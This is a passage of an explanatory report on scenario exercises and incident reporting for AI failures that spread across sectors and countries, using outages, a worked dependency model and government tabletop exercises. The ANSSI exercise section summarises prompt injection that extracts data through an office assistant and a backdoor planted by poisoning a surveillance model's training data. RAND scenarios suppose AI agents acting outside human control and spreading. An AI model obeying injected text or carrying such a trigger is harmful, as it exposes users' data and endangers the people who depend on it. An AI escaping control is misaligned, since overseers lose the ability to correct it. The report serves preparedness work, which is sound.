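# Scenario Exercises and Incident Reporting for AI Failures That Spread Across Sectors and Borders

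## How AI failures spread between sectors and countries

Many organisations rent artificial intelligence instead of building it. A bank, a hospital and a delivery company may all send requests to the same large AI model, which one company runs in data centres that may be in another country. A model, cloud service or supplier that many organisations rely on is a shared dependency. If it stops working or starts giving wrong answers, all of its users can be in difficulty at once, and so can the people who rely on those users.

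Governments have two tools for seeing how AI failures spread. A scenario exercise is a rehearsal in which people or systems respond to an invented event, to find weak points before anything has failed. Incident reporting is a duty, usually legal, to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Both tools depend on some prior idea of how failures spread, because that idea determines which organisations take part in the exercise and which events companies must report.

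There is little published evidence on how AI failures spread. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO, covers research on the security of frontier AI (large general-purpose models and the software agents built on them) in critical infrastructure such as energy, water, health care and finance. Of the 226 sources kept after screening, only 23 dealt with failures passing from one system to another, while 157 dealt with the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders. The reviewers attribute this gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades and confirming that AI caused them. The counts don't measure how often cascades happen, but the gap explains why most discussion of AI cascades relies on outages in other technology and on worked examples.

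### Cascades, common causes and attacks

A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, a power cut can stop a water pump, which leaves a hospital without water. Jiang and Haimes (2004), in *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems*, described the pattern as an initial loss that spreads to other systems and can end in a much larger loss.

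In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a faulty or attacked component. For example, two pumps with the same type of faulty bearing can seize up on the same day, even if no pipe connects them.

Real events often combine cascades with common-cause failures. When a cloud provider's outage takes down ten banks, the failure cascades from the provider to each bank, but it is a common-cause failure among the banks because none of them passed it to another. Cutting or loosening a link can stop a cascade. For example, a hospital that can settle its bills a week late loses little when a payment firm is offline. Cutting the links between the ten banks would achieve nothing, because what they need is a spare provider without the same fault.

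An unintended technical fault and a deliberate attack can spread by the same routes. Thapa and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment. An out-of-date manual could produce the same bad recommendation without an attacker, and for the first hours the control room might have no way to tell which had happened. Engineers can recover from a fault by repairing the defect and restarting, but after an attack they also have to establish that the intruder has gone, because an intruder who is still inside can choose when to strike again.

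### Routes of spread

Failures can spread through a supplier's faulty update. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells protective software that runs on its customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a file meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file caused the software to read outside its permitted memory, which crashed Windows. Many machines restarted and then crashed again. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the release as part of the company's regular operations.

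CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, so it was live for only 78 minutes. Recovery took far longer, with about 99% of installations of the affected type online again on 29 July, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Microsoft put the number of crashed devices at about 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows machines, yet TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* lists hospitals and airlines among the organisations with major disruption. The percentage understates the harm because other people's work depended on so many of the machines.

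A hosted AI model can spread a fault in much the same way. When a provider replaces the model behind its service, every customer not locked to an older version receives the new model's defects on the same day. Unlike a computer crash, a drop in accuracy may go unnoticed for some time because the model keeps answering.

Failures can also spread through dependence on one cloud provider, as the failure of Google Cloud in London on 20 October 2026 shows. Google Cloud (2026) explains in a detailed incident report that the data centre had two mains feeds, batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes, and diesel generators to take over from the batteries. Engineers had opened the breaker on one feed for repairs, so the other was carrying the full load. At 06:53 British time, an underground cable outside the site failed and the second feed lost power.

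The generators should then have started. They had an active controller and a standby controller, but both ran the same logic and read sensors upstream of the open breaker, where the cable under repair was still live. The logic therefore detected a normal supply and sent no start signal. At 07:00 the batteries ran out and the computers lost power. This was a small-scale common-cause failure, because the standby controller had the same fault as the active one.

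Google divides its London region into three zones and designs its regional services to survive the loss of one. Within minutes, automatic systems began to move work from the zone that had lost power to the other two. This filled the available computing capacity there, and customers who had nothing in the failed zone began to see delays and errors. Some services also had hidden weaknesses. Apigee X, a product that manages traffic between programs, is meant to keep one copy of its data in each zone and needs two of the three copies to work. A scheduling error had put two copies in the zone that lost power, so Apigee X returned errors for more than seven hours. Power was back in the data halls by 08:20, but storage devices that had shut down abruptly needed hours to recover, and the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

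The consequences reached well beyond Google's direct customers. Customers of the British digital bank Revolut could not pay by card, transfer money or withdraw cash. The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026) reported the same problems for Revolut's customers in Singapore. Ingham (2026), in *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*, reported that customers of other businesses also had problems, including those of the bank Lloyds, a delivery company and a property website. The courts service reported trouble with its video platform for remote hearings that morning, but it was unclear whether Google's failure was the cause.

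Google wrote that it had found no impact outside its London region. This is consistent with the disruption in Singapore, which came through Revolut while Google's own services outside London kept running.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In its *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech of late October 2026, the chair of the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the EU, described "last week's Revolut outage" alongside CrowdStrike's update. In another speech, FSB Secretary General John Schindler made the connection to AI, saying that a weakness in one provider or one widely used model could affect many institutions in several jurisdictions.

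Automated systems can also spread a failure by reacting to one another. Shifting demand to spare capacity elsewhere usually helps. Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, argued that economic links between regions tend to dampen a disruption, because buyers can switch to regions with spare capacity. They found that after hurricanes Katrina and Rita, refineries further from the damage had better supplies of crude oil. Google's use of three zones relies on the same principle, but in London the transfer was sudden and the spare capacity ran out, so an automatic safeguard spread the failure to healthy zones.

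Thapa and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse. Protective systems close together can amplify each other's corrections instead of damping them. A tampered forecast of electricity demand could lead to a wrong dispatch decision, which could trip protective relays and cut power to several systems. Failures in physical networks have often taken hours to spread, giving operators time to respond, but software may leave them far less time. Wrong data can be harder to catch than a missing signal because manipulated readings within the normal range are difficult to detect, as Haimes and colleagues noted of control systems. These arguments are plausible but rest largely on reasoning about mechanisms, with few documented cases to support them.

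Loss of public confidence can spread a failure between banks that have no technical link. Customers who cannot reach their money may try to withdraw it as soon as they can, customers of other banks may follow, and digital banking lets deposits move very fast. The Single Resolution Board's chair described a hard case in which a technical incident makes a bank's data unreliable while money is flowing out, so the authorities cannot establish whether the bank is failing. They must either wait for good data while the bank may weaken further, or act without it and risk acting wrongly. Revolut told the public on 20 October that customers' money and data were safe, partly to prevent such a loss of confidence.

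People who plan for AI failures use events like CrowdStrike's update and the London power failure as analogies, although neither was an AI failure. They do so because a hosted AI model, like the services that failed, serves many customers from a few sites and changes through central updates. It also runs on the same kind of infrastructure. The products that Google listed as affected in London included its speech-recognition service and Vertex AI Prediction, which customers use to run machine-learning models. The comparison is good for an AI service that stops, but weaker for one that keeps running and gives bad answers or takes harmful actions on its users' behalf.

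### A worked example: 30 hours without a model

In a hypothetical case, a company in California runs an AI model that customers use over the internet. The model fails for 30 hours before service returns, and nobody dies. Payment firms in Germany and France use the model to screen transactions for fraud. Hospitals in France use it to sort referrals and draft letters, and they also rely on the payment firms to pay suppliers and temporary staff.

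The inoperability input-output model offers a simple way to put numbers on the chain. It descends from the work of Wassily Leontief, an economist who described an economy by how much each industry uses of every other industry's output. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted the method to infrastructure in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). "Inoperability" is the share of its normal output that a system cannot deliver, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (completely stopped). Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gives the central equation, here without the asterisks that mark *A* and *c* in the original:

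**q = Aq + c**

Here *c* lists the losses that reach each system from outside. *A* is a table of dependencies, in which each entry gives how much of one system's loss passes to another. *q* lists each system's total loss after losses have spread between systems. *q* appears on both sides of the equation because each system's loss depends partly on the losses of the others.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the failure costs the provider 40% of its normal output, and nothing else strikes the payment firms or the hospitals from outside. Payments depend on the provider by 0.5. Hospitals depend on the provider by 0.2 and on payments by 0.1. Then:

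- Provider: 0.40
- Payment firms: 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20
- Hospitals: (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.1 × 0.20) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The hospitals lose 10% of their output. Eight percentage points of that loss come directly from the AI provider, and two come through the payment firms. A hospital that listed its AI suppliers would identify only the direct loss.

If the provider in turn depends on payments by 0.1, perhaps because its customers buy credit by card, the chain becomes a loop. The provider's loss is then 0.40 plus one tenth of the payment firms' loss, which is still half of the provider's. Substituting one into the other gives a provider loss of 0.40 + (0.05 × the provider's loss), which is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 42.1%. Going round the loop step by step gives the same answer, because the original 40 points return as 2 more, those 2 return as 0.1, and later additions are negligible.

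| | Loss without the loop | Loss with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | 40% | 42.1% |
| Payment firms | 20% | 21.1% |
| Hospitals | 10% | 10.5% |

For any number of systems, the solution is q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The formula adds up the effects of every path by which the first loss can reach each system, provided the loops are weak enough that the added effects shrink toward zero, as they do here.

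The model is linear, so doubling the initial loss always doubles the damage everywhere. Its original paper presents this linear version as a first-order approximation to a more general risk model. A linear equation cannot represent the breaking points that real services often have. Google's neighbouring zones in London, for example, handled extra work until they reached full capacity.

The dependencies are also fixed. If the payment firms could move half of the affected work to another AI model, their dependence would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Their loss would drop to 10%, and the hospitals' to 9%. Substitution can have an even larger effect. Oosterhaven and Többen, in *On the Sensitivity of Impact Estimates for Fixed Ratios Assumptions*, studied the 2013 German floods with an economic model that gave firms the greatest possible freedom to substitute, and found little or no indirect damage in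 the directly flooded regions. How far this finding applies to AI failures depends on whether a second AI model is ready for use and whether the two models share a cloud provider.

The model also leaves out time and place. The calculations above do not use the outage's length, so 30 minutes would produce the same percentages as 30 hours. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that the model averages across geography and time, which may hide concentrated risks, links between regions and the course of recovery. A 20% loss among payment firms could mean that one firm in five has stopped completely, or that every firm declines one payment in five. The calculation does not distinguish between these two very different emergencies. Later versions of the model include recovery over time and treat regions separately, but they need more data.

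Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, went further and argued that the method suits neither precise estimates nor decisions about which industries to help first. It leaves out most of the indirect gains from a disaster, such as the business that a rival AI provider would pick up in the invented case, and it tends to overstate the indirect losses it does measure. The model also usually takes its dependencies from official records of trade between industries, but a payment firm may spend very little on an AI service and still be unable to work without it. The example can therefore show how a loss passes along a chain and round a loop, but its percentages are not predictions about a real outage.

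### Incidents, near misses and reports

An incident is a system failure, attack or misuse that leads to disruption or harm. The 30-hour outage was an incident in this sense, although each reporting law defines the term more narrowly. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The London data centre would have had a near miss if power had returned within four minutes, because the batteries would have carried the load and customers would have noticed nothing. The generators would still have failed to start, and the same faulty logic would have remained in both controllers until the next power cut.

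A trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable or sends it to a higher authority, such as a death, a sum of money, a number of customers or a length of time. A trigger based on hours of lost service could cover the 30-hour case, but one based on deaths would not. The reporting clock is the time allowed between learning of an event and reporting it. If the clock allows more than 30 hours, the provider can send its first report after service has returned, when it is too late to help with the response, though the report can still provide lessons.

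Escalation means passing an incident to a body with wider powers, such as a national crisis centre or an international channel. In the example, a German financial supervisor would hear from payment firms and a French health authority from hospitals. Neither would have an obvious reason to suspect a company in California until someone compared their reports.

The organisers of an exercise can study a failure that has never happened, which an incident report cannot cover. They can bring together the provider, the payment firms, the hospitals and their supervisors, extend the outage from 30 hours to 60, move it to payday, and see who contacts whom. They can add a rumour that deposits are unsafe, which no responsible authority would test on the public. They can also check whether a hospital manager knows about the two points of loss that come through payments. Even for failures that did happen,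 incident reports seldom record what people would have decided if the outcome had been worse.

The organisers, though, can rehearse only the dependencies that they or the participants know about. Before 20 October, organisers of an exercise on the loss of one London zone would probably have assumed that Apigee X kept its three copies in three zones, because that was the design. Only a real failure and a detailed report on it revealed that two copies were in the same place. Reports also give real durations and losses, which the organisers of an exercise have to invent. But each organisation reports only the part of the event that it can observe. In the 30-hour case, the provider could report its own 40%, and each payment firm its share of the 20%. An authority would find the two points that reached the hospitals through payments only if it read the hospitals' reports alongside those of the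 payment firms.

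## How a scenario exercise is designed to expose spread

An exercise can rehearse only known dependencies, so planners do most of the work before it begins. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed for its own crisis exercises. Its American counterpart, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), applies to emergencies of every kind.

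### From the question to the fixes

Organisers begin with the question that the exercise should answer. An observer can time how long a French hospital and a German payment firm take to discover that the same supplier has failed them both, whereas "Are we ready for an AI outage?" is too broad to settle in an afternoon. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) begins even earlier, with whether the exercise is worth building.

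The organisers then map the dependencies. Zacharis and colleagues recommend documenting the connections between systems, the flows of data and the points where one team hands work to another. They warn that an organiser who tests one email server in isolation misses whatever depends on it, and that one who leaves out key suppliers gets false confidence. They also warn that testing everything dilutes the results, so they advise choosing two or three critical processes. It is hard to keep an exercise about spread that narrow, because following a failure across sectors means adding organisations. One compromise is to follow a single service, such as paying a hospital's temporary staff, through every organisation it depends on.

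Once the map is ready, the organisers choose a starting fault. A small fault in a heavily shared component, such as one bad update, usually teaches more about spread than a disaster that strikes everyone directly. They then write the injects, the pieces of new information that move the scenario on. A timeline called the master scenario event list sets out when each inject arrives, who receives it and by what channel. Zacharis and colleagues suggest writing the expected response next to each inject, which gives observers something to measure. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) warns that too many injects can overwhelm people, and describes a tool that adjusted the flow as an exercise progressed.

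The organisers then assign roles. Players respond to the scenario as they would at work, facilitators deliver the injects and control the pace, and observers take notes. The observers must stay silent even when players make mistakes, because a hint would spoil the evidence. The organisers also decide what each player can see and rehearse the whole list of injects among themselves to catch errors.

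The exercise then runs in turns, in which the players receive information, discuss it and decide what to do. Observers log every decision and inject with its time, including injects that facilitators improvise. The organisers can then tell whether the players took three hours or twenty to find the shared supplier.

Zacharis and colleagues recommend a "hotwash" debrief straight after the exercise and a "coldwash" debrief days or weeks later, when people have had time to reflect. The organisers then write the after-action report, which compares what happened with the objectives and explains the gaps. Finally, they give each fix an owner and a deadline.

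### Four types and what they cost

In a tabletop exercise, players say what they would do without touching any live system. In a functional simulation, which Zacharis and colleagues call an operational exercise, staff carry out their real procedures in a simulated environment. A live penetration test sends authorised attackers against working systems, and financial regulators have a version in which the attackers imitate real criminals and spies. In a quantitative stress test, analysts apply a shock to a model and calculate the losses. The inoperability model in the 30-hour example could serve as a very simple test of this kind. ENISA uses "stress test" more broadly. According to CyberExperts' *ENISA Unveils Cyber Stress Test Handbook to Fortify EU Resilience*, the agency's 2025 handbook gives authorities a five-step method for checking how well critical sectors withstand and recover from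 cyber incidents.

| Type | Cost | Realism | What it can reveal about spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Lowest: a few hours to run | Good on people and authority; systems work as the players assume | Unknown dependencies, missing contacts, decisions that conflict |
| Functional simulation | High: often more than a day to run | Real procedures and time pressure; the simulated systems may lack the flaws of the real ones | Slow handovers, overloaded teams, fallbacks that fail in use |
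| Live penetration test | Specialist staff, plus the risk of disrupting a real service | Highest for technical defences, within a narrow scope | How far an intruder can move between connected systems |
| Quantitative stress test | Cheap to repeat, expensive to supply with good data | Only as good as the data and equations; usually no human decisions | The size of losses, indirect paths, loops |

Zacharis and colleagues estimate that a tabletop takes four to eight weeks to plan and an operational exercise more than 32. Elsewhere they advise starting at least six months ahead for any exercise, and they offer a rule of thumb for the preparation time in months:

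**6 + (days × complexity × stakeholders) ÷ experience**

"Days" is the length of the exercise, with a minimum of half a day. The other three are scores from 1 to 5, and a stakeholder score of 5 means several outside partners. A half-day tabletop with a complexity of 2, a stakeholder score of 5 and a planning team with an experience score of 3 needs 6 + (0.5 × 2 × 5) ÷ 3, or about 7.7 months. A two-day operational exercise with a complexity of 5 and the same stakeholders and planners needs about 23 months.

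The formula is rough, but it may explain why cross-sector exercises are so often tabletops. Raising the stakeholder score from 2 to 5 adds one month to the tabletop but ten months to the operational exercise.

Each type also gives different information about the same link. In the 30-hour case, a calculation can estimate the loss that reaches the hospitals through the payment firms. A tabletop can show whether hospital managers know about that link, and a functional simulation can show whether the finance office can pay an agency by hand.

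### Four choices that decide what players can discover

Organisers first have to decide whether to invite the sectors that depend on the AI provider's customers. If only the provider and its direct customers attend, the scenario doesn't go beyond those customers. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a much broader tabletop exercise run by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. It had about 200 participants from 70 organisations, including pipeline, electricity, communications and rail companies and every level of government, and it concentrated on the links between sectors during a long cyber conflict. Few organisers can assemble so many people. A facilitator can play an absent organisation, such as a hospital, but can raise only the problems that the organisers already thought of.

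The second choice is whether to give players different information. In a real outage, the payment firm knows about its declined transactions and the hospital about its stalled referrals. If both read the same briefing, the organisers have already connected the two problems for them, which is the hardest part of detection. Seating the organisations at separate tables and having them telephone each other makes the players do that work themselves. A shared briefing suits an exercise meant to test what leaders would decide once they have the facts.

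Hiding the cause matters because the right response often depends on it. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes an exercise that opened with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants who suspected China favoured an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. Those who suspected an AI system acting outside human control wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Participants thought these responses were incompatible, so they looked for steps that would be useful in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. They would have had little reason to look for such steps if the briefing had named the culprit.

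The fourth choice is how long the scenario clock runs. The first effects of an outage appear within minutes, but second-round effects often appear only after a backlog builds or a bill falls due. In the 30-hour case, the hospital loses its referral tool immediately but notices the payment problem only when a supplier complains. An exercise that covered only the first two hours would miss the payment problem. A half-day exercise can cover several days of events by skipping ahead, but each skip leaves out decisions that players might have made.

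### RAND's "Day After" method

RAND developed its "Day After" method in the early 1990s. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *The Day After...” Study*, used it to explore the spread of nuclear weapons, asking teams to respond to scenarios in which someone had used one. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, then applied it to attacks on computer networks. Their version took about four hours and had three steps:

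1. **The day of.** Eight to ten people under a chair act as senior advisers to a national leader, such as the US president. They read a report on a crisis that is just beginning, and revise a draft memo setting out the issues and options for a meeting that is about to start.
2. **The day after.** The scenario jumps to a later point in the same crisis, after a major attack. The group receives a new report and revises a second memo.
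3. **The day before.** The group returns to the present, or close to it, and revises a memo on what the government could do now to prevent such a crisis or reduce the damage.

Participants received the papers for the second and third steps only on the day of the exercise. Two or more groups usually worked through the same material at the same time and compared results after each step. Each group has to commit to its choices in the memo, and the comparison shows where groups with the same facts chose differently. In the third step, participants turn the experience into proposals while it is still fresh.

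The jump between the first two steps makes the method well suited to second-round effects, because nobody has to play through the hours in between. But the organisers write the second report in advance, so the crisis grows as planned however well or badly the players decide in the first step. The method therefore can't show how the players' own choices would have spread or contained the failure. A facilitator who adapts the injects can show some of this, but that makes runs harder to compare.

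Smith and colleagues describe a shorter, later version of the exercise. It lasts two hours and has two turns, and its 10 to 16 participants don't need to prepare. In the first turn, participants aren't told what caused the crisis. The second turn, set a week later, reveals that AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading. A notetaker records the discussion, and some runs of RAND's AI exercises end with the question of what could have prevented the crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same method with German, Dutch and French officials (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

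### The 30-hour outage as an exercise

The invented outage from the previous section can become a half-day tabletop exercise. The players are the Californian AI provider, a German and a French payment firm, a French hospital, the two countries' financial supervisors and the French health authority. Each sits at a separate table and may contact the others only by phone or message. The outage starts with a defective software update at the provider, but the organisers do not tell the players this. It begins at 07:00 on a Tuesday in Paris, which is 22:00 on Monday in California, when the provider has only night staff on duty.

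| Scenario time | Who receives the inject | New information | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Both payment firms | The fraud-screening model has stopped answering. The provider's status page shows normal service. | Whether each firm has a fallback, and who may let payments through unscreened |
| Hour 3 | Hospital | The referral tool has stopped. The IT desk suspects the hospital's own network. | Whether the hospital traces the fault to its supplier and tells anyone outside |
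| Hour 9 | Hospital | A staffing agency reports a missing payment and will not confirm tonight's nurses. | Whether the hospital knows that it depends on the payment firms, and whom it calls |
| Hour 13 | Provider and German supervisor | An anonymous message claims that the outage is an attack. Bank customers post that their money is unsafe. | Whether players can act and speak publicly without knowing the cause |
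| Hour 25 | French payment firm and both supervisors | The firm's backup AI model is slowing down because many other customers have switched to it. | Whether anyone checked the spare capacity, and whether the supervisors combine their reports |
| Hour 30 | Everyone | Service returns. The provider finds its defective update, and learns that the same defect almost stopped the service two weeks earlier. | Whether anyone would have heard about the near miss, and who owns each fix |

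Facilitators could allow about 25 minutes for each inject and leave the rest of the half day for the debrief. They mainly measure when, in scenario time, someone first names the provider as the source of both the payment firms' and the hospital's trouble. The information needed to make that connection is available from hour 3 but split between tables. If participants don't make the connection until the final inject, the observers' log should show which call they failed to make.

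The slowing backup at hour 25 copies the overload of Google's two healthy zones in London.

The script can also test the rules for escalation. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for involving international bodies to ten AI incidents, asking whether each incident would have triggered the criteria and on what evidence at the time. Observers can ask the same after every inject. Three of the criteria fit this script closely: a root cause shared with other incidents, a failure that countries can contain only by working together, and a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere. The hour 25 inject adds a legal test, because by then the outage has met two thresholds in the EU's incident rules for finance by lasting more than 24 hours and affecting two EU countries.

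Organisers who plan a harder version should run this one first, to have a baseline for comparison.

### Objections and evidence

Critics of exercises argue that the findings merely repeat the assumptions written into the invented scenario. The 1995 runs of RAND's network-attack exercise give this criticism some support. Molander and colleagues chose their scenario partly because they already had a tested structure for it, and they acknowledged deliberately packing severe threats into a short period. Most groups came to see the threat as more serious as the exercise went on. The exercise could not show whether participants had learned something true or were reacting to a script written to alarm them.

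Organisers can reduce this problem by starting from documented events, as Gomez and colleagues did before varying details such as the number of countries affected. They can also invite people from the dependent organisations, who can correct the map. Neither remedy reveals a dependency that nobody knows about, such as the storage of both copies of Apigee X's data in one London zone. The objection is strongest when people use an exercise to estimate how likely or how costly a cascade would be. It is weaker when they use one to find specific gaps, because a gap such as a missing phone number exists regardless of which scenario revealed it.

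People may also perform for the observers. A manager whose regulator is across the table may follow the official plan more faithfully than they would in a real incident at three in the morning, or claim that a fallback is ready when it isn't. Organisers can promise that nobody will face blame, keep the observers neutral and ask for the document or contact list behind each answer. They can also withhold information, since a hospital manager who feigns calm or diligence still can't feign knowledge of a payment link that nobody has mentioned. The times at which players discover things are therefore better evidence than what they say they would do.

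A third complaint is that organisers rarely publish or repeat their exercises. Secrecy is sometimes unavoidable. MITRE's exercise was classified, and its organisers shared only the unclassified results. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, did release an after-action report on an exercise about a state attack on critical infrastructure. The report recommended action on the concentration of IT in a few suppliers, and acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to answer some questions.

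RAND is an exception because it repeats its exercises. It ran the 1995 exercise six times, and Girven, who writes about RAND's AI exercises, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. Repetition matters because groups disagree. In June 1995, seven teams worked through the same crisis on the same day. One concluded that a protected minimum set of national information systems was neither feasible nor affordable, while another thought the country needed one and wanted the Defense Department to be responsible for it. A single run would have produced only one of those answers. But even repeated runs are hard to compare if the organisers change the script and the mix of participants between them, as RAND did in both series.

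The hardest objection to answer is that discussing a system does not test it. In a tabletop about the London data centre, someone would have said that the generators start when the mains fail, and the exercise would have moved on. Finding the faulty logic would have required a live test with one feed out for repair. Defenders reply that tabletops test people and that organisers should test machines in other ways. That is fair, provided the after-action report lists the technical claims that players took on trust and someone then tests them.

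There is little direct evidence on whether exercises improve performance in later emergencies. FEMA's *The NSEC Foundation Program*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, calls exercises cost-effective. ECSO's *Cyber Exercise Scenario Development* (2024), a white paper from a European cybersecurity association, says regular exercises improve detection and response. Both organisations promote exercises, so their endorsements are weak evidence.

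Zacharis and colleagues recommend measuring results at four levels: how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation performs better. The first two are easy to measure on the day, but the last two require a follow-up months later. Serious incidents are also too rare and varied for simple comparisons, and organisations that choose to hold exercises may already have been better prepared.

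Research so far has focused mostly on what happens during the exercise. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) looked for predictors of success in sessions of roughly 90 minutes, in which participants acted as an incident response team. The immersive-training study that warned about too many injects left open how to evaluate such exercises and how far their results generalise. Any organiser could run a simple test by holding a second exercise six months later, with a different fault but the same hidden link between sectors, to see whether the players find the link sooner. An improvement would show that they had retained the lesson, but not that they would apply it in a real outage.

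## What government and company AI exercises have found

In June 2024, US officials and AI companies held their first joint exercise simulating an attack on an AI system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works to protect American government networks and infrastructure, organised it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people. CISA kept the scenario secret, and a JCDC official said only that it dealt with current threats and how government and companies could share information about them. The official also said the exercise gave each side a better idea of whom to contact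 after an AI incident.

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year. CISA used it to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure firms that were building AI into their operations. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included finding out how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and what they need from government and each other. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA later posted scenarios from the series, but the main public result was guidance. The published material does not show how long an infrastructure firm and its AI supplier took to realise that they had the same problem.

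### CISA's playbook and its decline

CISA published that guidance, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, its checklist covers the incident or vulnerability, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affects. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with the information. It urges partners to share "early and often" because it is hard to identify the root cause of a security problem in an AI system. This is sensible advice for a cascade, since an incomplete report on the first day can still match one from another organisation.

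The playbook is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. In the 30-hour outage, if a payment firm and a hospital both filled in the checklist, they would name the same failed model and CISA could connect their reports, but the playbook would not require either of them to report.

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. The press release announcing it is now archived, with a notice that archived pages may not reflect current policy. This does not mean the playbook has been withdrawn, but CISA has lost many of the people who would make it work. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reported that in March 2025 CISA's parent department closed an advisory council through which officials and companies had shared information about threats. JCDC then lost its contractors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had written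 memos, arranged meetings and helped manage relations with more than 100 other agencies, and only a few federal employees remained to do that work.

By April 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to a member of Congress quoted in PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security*. A Trump administration budget proposal would also remove the agency's work on international partnerships, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Proposed CISA Cuts Spark Alarm Among Cybersecurity Experts*. Officials have announced that they are developing a framework for collaboration on AI security, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*, and it may succeed the playbook. The clearest gain from the first exercise was the contacts it produced, and staff cuts erase that kind of gain fastest.

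### One supplier and two victims in France

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published much more about its own exercise, held on 11 February 2025 during an international AI summit in France. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 70 companies represented and 50 facilitators and observers.

The scenario, set out in ANSSI's briefing for facilitators, concerned a fictional AI supplier with two products. One was an open-source office assistant that summarised emails and searched documents. After researchers published a vulnerability in it, opportunistic attackers exploited it through prompt injection (inserting instructions into the text that a model reads) and extracted confidential data from several companies, including a financial firm. The other was a video-surveillance model that the supplier had adapted for an airport.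 State-backed attackers had been inside the supplier's network for some time and had tampered with the model's training data so that a particular image in front of a camera would make it misbehave. The model raised a false alarm, and the airport had to evacuate.

The companies that lost data suffered a common-cause failure because they all used the same vulnerable assistant. The airport's problem involved the same supplier but a different model and attacker, so switching off the assistant everywhere would not have protected the airport. After dealing with the data leak, a team still had to ask what else the supplier had sold and to whom.

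Participants found that suppliers often cannot fix an AI model with a patch, as they would ordinary software. Retraining is expensive, and an update can interfere with customers' changes to their own versions. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants discussed stopgaps such as stronger filters around the model, a temporary replacement and small targeted adjustments. They also wanted clearer rules on whether the supplier or the customer is responsible for each component. For a first response, they favoured disconnecting the compromised system from the internet but leaving it powered on to preserve evidence.

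Participants also thought it was harder to tell an attack from a malfunction in AI than in other systems, and wanted crisis teams with enough mixed expertise to decide which had occurred. They seem to have disagreed about how much existing crisis plans need to change. The summary of their discussions first calls for a significant overhaul, then concludes that organisations only need to add AI to the plans they have. ANSSI's recommendations follow the second view, and include listing the critical processes that depend on AI systems and preparing manual procedures to replace those systems.

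The exercise was better at producing ideas than at testing participants. ANSSI believed that AI specialists and security specialists cooperated too little, so it mixed them evenly across the crisis rooms and gave them questions to discuss after each inject. This suited the exercise's purpose, but no room represented only the airport or only the financial firm, so the exercise could not show how long separate victims would take to discover that they shared a supplier.

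ANSSI released the scenario, players' guide and facilitators' notes in English, so another organiser could run the same exercise with the victims separated. French organisations can rehearse on a large scale, as more than 5,000 people from 1,000 organisations took part in a general cyber exercise in September 2025, according to ANSSI's *REMPAR25* (2025).

### Three European cabinets and a misused model

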